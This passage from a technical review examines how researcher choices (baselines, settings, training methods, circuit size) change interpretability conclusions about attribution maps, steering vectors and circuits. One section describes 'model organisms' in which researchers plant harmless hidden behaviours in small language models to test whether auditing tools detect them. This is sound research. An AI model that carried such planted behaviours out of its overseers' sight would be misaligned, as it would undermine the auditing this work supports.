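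That second conclusion has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the smallest weights should come first. In the example, the average total is 3.5 + 6 = 9.5 if feature 1 comes first and 5.5 + 6 = 11.5 if feature 2 does, so feature 1 should come first with either baseline. The published result would hold if the program subtracted the noise, or, with positive weights, if it scored the size of the change.

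The broader claim that the best order depends on the baseline still holds after this correction. With the same weights and the input (2, 1), setting features to zero gives a total of 2 if feature 2 comes first and 5 if feature 1 does. Adding noise instead gives 19.5 and 17.5, respectively.

Picard and colleagues then computed deletion scores on ResNet50 for more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs. Their baselines included noise, single values, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that made a favoured method look better. The rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

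To compute an insertion score, the program instead starts with an image made entirely of the baseline and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high total is good. In the linear model, the methods optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion, which suggests that insertion should depend on the baseline just as much. But on ResNet50, with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, the insertion rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings.

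Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. At each step, they measured how far the network's internal representation of the image was from that of the nearest training example. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. An insertion run starts with something like static or a uniform colour, so a method scores well if it quickly restores enough of the picture to bring it close to the training data.

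The stable ranking may reflect how the network handles strange images rather than which pixels it used in the original. This explanation fits the measurements, but a more direct test would be to leave out the steps with strange images and see whether the ranking becomes unstable.

Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but this also gave rankings that changed with the baseline. Picard and colleagues propose generating a baseline for each network by feature visualization. They use MACO to find an image that brings the activations in the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This image removed information while departing less from the training data than the fixed baselines did. But the baseline now also depends on the settings of feature visualization, and a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training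 data doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

### Attribution scores and small changes

People often take a positive attribution score to mean that slightly increasing the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Both methods satisfy completeness, and both score a feature independently of the others if it does not interact with them. For any method with these two properties and a sufficiently flexible network, no rule that infers the effect of a small change from the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

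A function of one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, so completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose f(1) = 1 and f is increasing at x = 1. If f(0) = 0, the score is 1, and if f(0) = 2, the score is −1. The function is the same near the input in both cases and differs only further away.

The plain gradient answers this question correctly for sufficiently small changes. Integrated gradients scores instead describe the difference from the baseline, so researchers shouldn't use them to predict the effect of a small change. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limitation, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups of features together.

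Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attribution scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with a baseline that set each feature to its minimum.

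They suggest instead changing the feature and running the network again. This answers the question directly but can take a lot of computation. For ten features, a 5% change in their values, and a network whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time.

### The null-space proof for steering vectors

The later layers of a language model turn the steered activations, h + αv, into logits for the next token. For small changes, the effect is approximately linear:

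o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where o is the list of logits and J, called the Jacobian, records how fast each logit changes with each activation. The null space of J contains every direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a direction to v makes no difference to the logits in this approximation, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. If one nonzero direction is in the null space, so are all its multiples, and infinitely many vectors then have the same effect as v. This is the proof in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*.

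Suppose there are two activations and one logit, and J = (1, 1). The vector (1, 0) raises the logit by 1. The direction (1, −1) is in the null space of J, so adding any multiple of it to (1, 0) gives another vector with the same effect. Two examples are (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), and (−1, 2), which points partly in the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.45. We therefore can't single out any of these vectors as the true one from its effect on the logit.

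A real language model may not have an exact null space. It typically has tens of thousands of logits but only a few thousand activations in a layer, so every direction could affect some logit slightly. The paper argues that many directions have a negligible effect. J also depends on the prompt, and the proof needs a direction that has no effect on the logits for any prompt. If J is (1, 1) for one prompt and (1, −1) for another, each J has a null space, but no nonzero direction is in both.

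To estimate the size of the null space, the researchers collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions in which they varied noticeably. But changing the activations in a direction where they rarely vary could still have a large effect on the logits. The number of prompts also limits the count. With one set of activations per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the directions in a layer with 4,096 activations would show no variation in any model. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the directions without noticeable variation match the null space of J.

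### Tests of steering vectors on language models

The paper's experiments used two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the researchers computed v as the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to v. They steered the model on 100 new prompts, with v alone and with the sum, and used automated classifiers to score the trait in the outputs.

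The paper reports Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treats values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors, the average size of d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. With 50 random vectors it reached 0.29, and in a test with different kinds of prompts it rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes the value of 0.7 to variable classifier scores, but for a given difference in averages, more variable scores make d smaller.

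These results are difficult to interpret because the paper does not report the length of v. If v had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would produce a vector whose cosine similarity with v is 0.995. The experiment would then show only that two almost identical vectors have almost identical effects. The researchers also varied the steering strength from 0 to 3 and found similar scores throughout, but the strength multiplies both v and the perpendicular vector, so their relative size stays the same.

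A separate test used vectors orthogonal to v and of the same length, and measured the next-token logits. Adding an orthogonal vector shifted the logits 54% to 105% as much as v had, so the outputs were not equivalent. This is expected, because a vector orthogonal to v need not be in the null space. In the example with J = (1, 1), adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) doubles the effect.

The paper emphasizes a different comparison, in which adding an orthogonal vector to v changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one, so it should cause a larger change. If the two effects are perpendicular and equally large, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, close to the value expected for random vectors with no special property.

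The researchers also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, so the two vectors could differ much more. For sentiment in Llama, their cosine similarity was −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions, but d was only 0.19. Across all ten combinations of trait and model, the absolute value of d never exceeded about 0.25.

This is the paper's most striking result, but its meaning depends on whether either vector changed the sentiment. Suppose the average score is 0.40 without steering. If one vector raises it to 0.80 and the other to 0.78, two very different vectors have similar effects. If they raise it to 0.42 and 0.41, neither has much effect, and any two ineffective vectors would pass the test. The paper plots scores for v at several strengths, but for this comparison it gives only the difference between the two vectors' scores.

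A small measured difference also does not show that the true difference is small. With two independent sets of 100 scores, a measured d of 0.12 would be compatible with true values from about −0.16 to 0.40. Using the same prompts for both vectors could narrow this range. To show equivalence, a researcher would set the largest negligible difference in advance and check that the whole range falls within that limit in either direction. The limit should be much smaller than the effect of steering, because if steering changes a trait by only 0.3 standard deviations, a difference of 0.2 is two-thirds of the effect.

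The proof is sound under its assumptions, but the experiments do not show that these models meet them. Cai and colleagues' orthogonal vectors are better evidence that more than one direction can work, because the researchers trained each set to produce the effect and measured its accuracy separately.

### Every circuit in a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used exhaustive search instead of a proof. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

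For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8. They also started with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for units that could carry out the steps. They tested each match with activation patching, checking that the output changed as the formula predicted. 159 matches passed perfectly, with at least one for each formula.

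Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

Some of these explanations differ only trivially. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "not (both or neither)", which state the same rule. In one network, these two formulas matched the same pairs of units, with the meanings of high and low activations swapped. XOR also has only four input cases, so it is a weak test of a circuit.

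Méloux and colleagues found the same problem beyond XOR, in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They note that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network. They are a greater problem for a researcher who claims to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour. Selecting for simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

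### Possible failures and typical failures

A proof that an explanation can fail does not show how often it fails. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, so training could plausibly produce them. But particular training data could make such functions rare. To calculate how often explanations fail, researchers would need to know which functions training tends to produce on realistic data, and this is an open problem.

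People can use visualizations to predict which of two photographs activates a unit more, at least when one activates it very strongly and the other very weakly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a prediction rule to work for some functions as long as it fails for others. If trained networks mostly contain functions for which the rule works, it could be useful even though it isn't guaranteed to be correct.

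Bilodeau and colleagues proved one average-case result, for functions of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for certain baselines, the attribution score and the slope had opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions. But the rate depends on the distribution of a, and nobody has a comparable distribution for trained networks. To measure how often conclusions about real networks depend on a researcher's choices, someone has to vary those choices and count how often the conclusions change.

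## Experiments that change one choice at a time

The simplest way to measure how much a choice matters is to hold every other setting fixed, change that one, and compare the results. Write a specification as s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ), with one value for each of k settings, and the result as r(s). If a researcher changes setting j from its usual value a to another defensible value b, the effect is

Δⱼ = r(s with sⱼ = b) − r(s with sⱼ = a).

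Because nothing else differs, any change beyond random variation must come from setting j. Repeating each run with new seeds shows how large that variation is.

### Changed pictures, scores and conclusions

The result r can be a picture, a score or a conclusion. Suppose an attribution map of a dog photograph gives 40% of the credit to the ears, 35% to the eyes and 25% to the collar, and the researcher concludes that the ears matter most. With a second setting, the shares are 37%, 35% and 28%, so the picture changes a little and the conclusion stays the same. With a third setting, the shares are 35%, 37% and 28%, so the picture again changes only a little, but the researcher now concludes that the eyes matter most.

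Whether the conclusion changes also depends on how specific it is. All three settings would have supported the less specific claim that the ears and eyes together matter more than the collar.

Scores come from a faithfulness metric, such as insertion or deletion, which measures how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Whether two maps look alike doesn't determine whether they get the same score. Most single-choice experiments report changes in pictures or scores, so readers often have to work out whether a conclusion would have changed.

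### Settings of attribution methods

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was an early systematic study of this kind, covering seven attribution methods, 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. Two classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were robust versions, trained partly on images with small, deliberately misleading pixel changes so that they learned to ignore such changes.

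One of the settings was the patch size in occlusion, which the researchers first tested on artificial 224-pixel-wide images of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball barely lowered the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The right patch size therefore depends on the object's size, which varies between photographs.

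They then changed the patch size on real photographs from 53 pixels to 52 or 54. The maps were almost identical, but for the two ordinary classifiers, the localization score, which measures how well a map picks out the main object, had a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean. Localization tests often draw a box around all pixels above a threshold, so small changes in a few pixels can move the edge of the box a long way.

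Averages over a dataset can hide this kind of variation. If a new seed raises the score by 0.2 on half the images and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average stays the same even though every score changed. Bansal and colleagues calculated the variation for each image separately and found that the standard deviation of the localization score averaged 51% of the mean for ordinary classifiers and 31% for robust ones. Papers that compare attribution methods commonly report only the dataset average.

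The researchers also compared settings by how much each one changed the dataset average. For LIME, changing the number of superpixels changed the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, which optimizes a mask, changing the number of iterations had 74 times the effect of changing the seed, and changing the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect. Testing only whether an average is stable across seeds therefore omits the settings most likely to change it.

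However, these ratios exaggerate the difference for a single image. A new seed shifts different images in different directions, so if these effects are independent, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks them by a factor of √1,735, or about 42. Averaging doesn't shrink the effect of a setting that shifts every image in the same direction. On a typical single image, the number of superpixels could therefore have as little as three times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius could have less effect than the seed.

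The comparison also depends on how far the researcher moves each setting. The number of iterations ranged from 10 to 450, with a default of 300. Some of the large effect may come from including 10 iterations, which few people would defend as a stopping point for an ordinary search.

A setting can also affect a comparison between two networks. Plain gradient maps are noisy for the ordinary ResNet-50 but show the outlines of objects for the robust one. When Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary network and increased the number of noisy copies averaged, its maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's plain gradient maps. They warn that smoothing can make two very different networks look alike. But they smoothed only one network's maps, and researchers would normally smooth both, so the test doesn't show how often smoothing would mislead researchers in practice.

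### Baselines and the best-scoring method

Researchers often use scores to decide which attribution method is best, and a single choice can change the conclusion. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compared standard integrated gradients with two methods that take other paths from the baseline to the input. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. The new spectral method adds the main structure of the image first and the fine detail later.

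The researchers ran each method with three baselines on 500 photographs and a ResNet18 classifier. The score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better:

| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

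The spectral method scores highest with a black or blurred baseline, and the guided method scores highest with the average colour. Two of the three pairs of baselines give different winners, so the flip rate for the conclusion about which method wins is 67%. But the guided method's lead is only 0.007 and could be due to the choice of photographs.

The size of the improvement depends even more on the baseline. The spectral method scores 2.2 times as high as ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline, but only 3% higher with a blurred one. The paper's main experiments use the black baseline, which is standard practice but also gives the new method its largest advantage. The paper instead emphasizes that the spectral method's score varies least between baselines, which is also true and is useful to someone who doesn't know which baseline to pick.

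The spectral method's overlap setting, ω, controls how much the stages of the path overlap. At ω = 1, the path becomes the straight line used by ordinary integrated gradients. On photographs of pets, with the same type of classifier, raising ω to 0.6 from the default of 0.4 lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below the 0.379 of ordinary integrated gradients. Scores were generally stable for ω between 0.3 and 0.5, so the method doesn't need exact tuning, but its advantage can disappear outside that range.

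All of these scores also need a rule for replacing pixels, and Picard and colleagues' work on deletion scores suggests that a different rule could change the ranking again.

### Limited evidence on feature visualization

There is less evidence of this kind for feature visualization. Researchers usually compare whole methods, or show images made with different penalty weights side by side, as Görgün and colleagues did for VITAL. When they measure the effect of a single choice, they often use the network's response, as Fel and colleagues did when they removed random transformations. That test showed that the choice changed the image and the score, but not that a viewer would reach a different conclusion about what a unit detects.

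Quantitative sweeps of a regularizer are rare. One of the closest examples is Cardoso and colleagues' experiment with different fluency penalties for optimized prompts. But their raters already knew what pattern to look for, so the ratings could not have shown whether the penalty would lead someone to a different interpretation.

A more direct test would visualize the same units at several penalty weights, show each participant images from only one weight, and ask what each unit detects. Two people may describe even the same image differently, so the researcher would also need to measure how often people disagree at a single weight. The penalty would matter only to the extent that people shown different weights disagree more often than people shown the same weight. Until someone does this for many units, the evidence that a penalty weight can change the interpretation is mostly simple mathematical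 examples and a few striking pictures.

### The source of a steering vector

Changing only one choice is harder in steering experiments because different vectors may need different layers and strengths. If a researcher uses the same layer for every vector, a vector may look weak only because that layer doesn't suit it. Tuning the layer and strength for each vector makes the comparison fairer, but the settings then differ between vectors and only the tuning procedure stays fixed.

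In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text from which they collected activations. They used a prompt that asks for the target behaviour, the same kind of prompt followed by an answer that shows the behaviour, or the answer alone. They also varied whether they took the activation at the last token or averaged activations over all tokens.

They tested 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer, on three language models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector came from 16 texts. A judge model counted an output as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates across the three models were:

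| Text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The success rate therefore ranged from 0.198 to 0.476, depending only on where the activations came from. The lowest rate came from a common method, averaging over texts that show the behaviour. A researcher who tried only that method might conclude that these models are hard to steer. The best source also differed between models. For Qwen2.5 7B, averaging over the prompt and answer (0.527) did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt (0.506).

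Each of these figures is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so the absolute rates are probably too high. To check whether this selection also explained the differences between sources, Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, over five random splits. The last token of the prompt beat the answer-only average by 0.217, 0.313 and 0.305 on the three models in the original results, and by 0.198, 0.287 and 0.281 on the test questions, so selection explains very little of the difference.

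Ye and colleagues argue that a vector works best when it is taken from a model that is about to produce the behaviour, rather than one that has just produced it. They tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has finished the task once the answer appears. Vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it. This fits their explanation, but the two kinds of vector differed in more than timing, so timing may not account for the whole gap. The first kind used the last token of prompts that contained instructions, examples or both, while the second averaged over a bare question and answer.

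Another choice is what to subtract. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors built from averages had a success rate of 0.288 with no subtraction and 0.601 when the researchers subtracted activations on contrasting examples. The rate rose to 0.863 when they instead subtracted activations on the same final question and unfinished answer, without the instructions and examples that called for the behaviour. This last subtraction removed what the two prompts had in common, such as the topic of the question.

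### Average effects and individual prompts

Steering can have a positive average effect even if it often fails. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* varied the type of prompt used to build a steering vector, while keeping the layer and the test prompts the same. The seven prompt types used different combinations of instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. The tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and covered 36 behaviours with 500 multiple-choice questions each.

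For every question, the researchers took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and measured how steering changed this difference. All seven prompt types raised the difference on average, but for each type it fell on between 29% and 43% of questions. A fall doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. If the difference falls from 5 to 4, the model still prefers the same answer, only less strongly.

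This result agrees with *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024), which found that steering varies widely between inputs and that its reliability depends mainly on the behaviour. In the 2025 experiments, the share of questions that steering shifted the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours and varied much less across prompt types.

The prompt type did change the vectors themselves. Vectors for the same behaviour with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. An extended version of the study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. For individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative.

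Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect but work on different questions. Suppose one vector moves the model's answers in the right direction on questions 1 to 6 out of 10, and another does so on questions 5 to 10. Each succeeds on 60% of the questions, but both succeed only on questions 5 and 6. In these experiments, a claim that a behaviour is easy to steer would usually still hold if the prompt type changed, but a claim about how the model responds to a particular question might not.

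### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers also test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are language models they train to show a particular behaviour. Since they know the behaviour, they can check whether a tool finds it. But their choice of training method can determine whether the tool seems to work.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour. Some methods trained the model to imitate examples of the behaviour, some used documents that described it, and some rewarded preferred answers over rejected ones.

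A tool might find a behaviour more easily just because the model shows it more often. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. With a few exceptions, each version's rate on new prompts was within 6 percentage points of a reference version's.

The tools' results still varied widely. One tool applied the logit lens to the difference between the trained and original models' activations, to see which words the training had promoted. For the submarine behaviour in the final layer of OLMo2 1B, relevant words received between 3.4% and 68.7% of the probability, depending on the training method. Someone who tested the tool on only one version could conclude that it works well or that it barely works.

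The researchers also trained models to imitate the outputs of other models that already had the behaviour. The imitators showed the behaviour about as often as the models they imitated. But an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, led to the correct behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the imitators.

Random variation in training seems too small to explain these differences. Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo cake models three times, each time with the data in a different order, and the results were usually similar. However, the tools found little of the cake behaviour in any version, so the scores had less room to vary. They acknowledge that they did not repeat this check for the other behaviours.

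The best layer for a tool also depended on the behaviour. In one test, the researchers steered a model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model, then asked another language model to guess the planted behaviour from the resulting text. This worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones when the behaviour concerned Italian food, but later layers worked better for submarines. Choosing a layer using one behaviour and applying it to the other would therefore underestimate the method. Szablewski and colleagues instead report the best of three layers for each model, which avoids this problem but makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

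### Interactions between choices

An experiment that changes one setting measures its effect with every other setting held at a single value. Two settings interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Ye and colleagues tested every combination of text and token position, so their results can show interactions that changing one choice at a time would have missed.

Suppose a researcher starts with the prompt only and averages over its tokens, for a success rate of 0.333. Switching to the last token raises it to 0.476, an improvement of 0.143. Going back and adding the answer to the text raises it to 0.426, an improvement of 0.093. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would give

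0.333 + 0.143 + 0.093 = 0.569.

With both changes, the measured rate is 0.248, the lowest of the four combinations, even though each change alone raises the rate. A plausible reason is that the last token of a prompt comes just before the model acts, while the last token of a completed answer comes after it has finished.

Bansal and colleagues found another interaction, between the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation and the network being explained. Increasing the radius made the maps noisier for the ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother and more concentrated for the robust one, so testing either network alone would have been misleading about the other.

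Szablewski and colleagues found a similar problem when they diluted the training data for a planted behaviour with an equal amount of unrelated data. Earlier work had found that dilution reliably made planted behaviours harder to find. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, dilution made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two and substantially easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

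Because choices interact, a conclusion can also pass every single-choice check and still be fragile. Suppose a map highlights the dog as long as the baseline is black or the smoothing is strong. If a researcher starts with a black baseline and strong smoothing, changing either setting alone leaves the dog highlighted, but changing both removes the highlight. After testing each setting separately, the researcher would report that the finding is robust to the baseline and to smoothing. This would be true of the tests, which never changed both settings together.

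Changing one choice at a time saves compute. With five settings and four options for each, a researcher needs one starting run and three more for each setting, or 16 in total. Testing every combination would take 4⁵, or 1,024 runs, so the smaller design leaves more than 98% of the combinations untested.

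## Experiments that vary many choices together

Most experiments that vary several settings together concern circuits, because a program can find and score a circuit without anyone looking at it.

### Many scores for one circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification. A language model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names remained.

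Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that go into a circuit's faithfulness score. A researcher chooses the ablation value, the patching direction, how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate inside or outside the circuit. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination.

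Miller and colleagues varied three of these choices on Wang's circuit, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it favours the wrong name. The median was well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis, in which they ablated connections and kept to the circuit's own token positions.

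Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on Wang's circuit.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny models compiled from known programs, for which a correct circuit should exist. In one of them, one connection carries only token positions. Replacing its value with the value from another input preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. The correct circuit therefore depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

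### A grid of 15,840 specifications

A preregistered multiverse analysis from August 2026 used the same model and task. Its motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. The question was whether a second competent analyst with the same model and software would file the same statement as a provider who used a circuit as evidence.

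The experiment crossed seven settings, including the objective used to score connections, the ablation value, the metric used to evaluate the circuit, and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. The circuits came from attribution-based methods such as edge attribution patching.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about the band of layers it occupies and its size class. Identical circuits therefore always give the same claim, and nobody can adjust the wording after seeing a circuit.

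If N specifications produce a claim, and n_c of them produce claim c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

and the modal share is the largest n_c divided by N. Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 between three claims. They form 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree. The flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69, and the modal share is 0.5.

In the experiment, 7,561 specifications produced a claim. The flip rate was 73.2%, so two analysts who each picked a specification at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Four equally common claims would give almost the same rate, 75%. The most common claim came from 41.1% of the specifications (the modal share). It differed from the second most common claim on a basic point, whether the circuit was in early or late layers.

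The evaluation metric was the most influential of the seven settings, but the flip rate was still 59.4% with the metric fixed. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if researchers adopted a standard metric.

### The effect of circuit size

A threshold rule, rather than one of the seven settings, determined circuit size for each specification, and sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. This distorted the pooled results, because circuits of different sizes tend to lead to different claims. Suppose ten small circuits all lead to claim A and ten large ones all lead to claim B. Then 100 of the 190 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 53%, even though circuits of the same size always agree.

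In the experiment, about four-fifths of the pairs compared circuits of different sizes, and roughly 85% of those pairs disagreed. When the researcher removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Fixing any of the seven settings reduced the rate by less, but 27.1% was still above the preregistered threshold for instability.

The average of 27.1% also hides large differences between sizes. The table compares discovered circuits with random ones that have the same number of connections:

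| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 45% of same-size pairs disagreed among circuits with at most 2,000 connections, but none did at 5,000 and 10,000 connections. The average therefore understates the instability of small circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand.

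Random circuits provide a baseline for how much claims vary when the discovery method contributes nothing. Among circuits of up to 200 connections, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones, so the discovery methods find something repeatable at those sizes. Pooling all sizes hides this, because random circuits then have the lower flip rate.

Random circuits of 1,000 or more connections always led to the same claim, even though they contain no information about the task. This is probably because a large random sample takes nearly the same share of connections from each layer every time. A low flip rate is therefore not evidence that a claim is correct, and the higher rate for discovered circuits of these sizes is not evidence that discovery failed.

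The experiment is also limited to one small model and one task. The researcher discarded 52.3% of the specifications because they produced no claim, and these could have raised or lowered the flip rate. The discards were uneven, so some metrics have more influence on the result than others. One of the software library's seven scoring objectives did not run on the library's own standard task.

A replication with 924 runs on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, is preregistered along with its criteria for success. The paper describes it as not yet run.

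### The filability criterion

The same paper proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim about a circuit is stable enough to file with a regulator. The provider lists every defensible option for each setting, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The provider then runs the specifications and reports the flip rate, the modal share and the share of specifications discarded. A claim is "filable" at tolerance α if

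modal share ≥ 1 − α.

At a tolerance of 10%, a claim passes only if at least 90% of the specifications support it. The most common claim about GPT-2 small is supported by 41.1% of the specifications, so it would pass only at a tolerance of 58.9% or more.

An advantage of this rule is that regulators need not decide which setting is correct. But a provider could pass by making the claim vague or by listing many near-copies of a favourable option. Large random circuits would also pass, with a modal share of 100%. The rule is therefore better at rejecting fragile claims than at confirming sound ones. A provider should also have to show that random circuits of the same size do not support the claim equally well.

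### Different circuits, one mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the circuits themselves change. It uses the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Across three language models and three tasks, the average index was 0.56 when the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts and searched again, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

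Part of the variation comes from the model. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's exact effect for individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Edge attribution patching added noise, and the standard deviation of its estimates often exceeded their mean.

They also compared seven combinations of settings on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts, but their overlap with a median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Circuits with almost the same error can therefore have very few connections in common. On indirect object identification, the overlap fell as low as 0.07, but this is less informative because those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with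 the model on at least 69% of prompts.

In the August 2026 experiment, the median overlap between circuits was 4%. Differences in circuit size partly explain this low figure. A circuit of 10 connections cannot have an overlap above 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Nearly a fifth of the pairs combined these two sizes.

Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They used a copying task in which a model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the opening words again, and must produce the word that followed them the first time. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using several groups of words that ranged from rare to common, and repeated each extraction three times with new words. In the largest model, circuits from the same group of words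 had an average overlap of only 0.385.

But these circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found with one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group they were found with, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five word conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. When the researchers swapped internal activations between word groups in these models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time.

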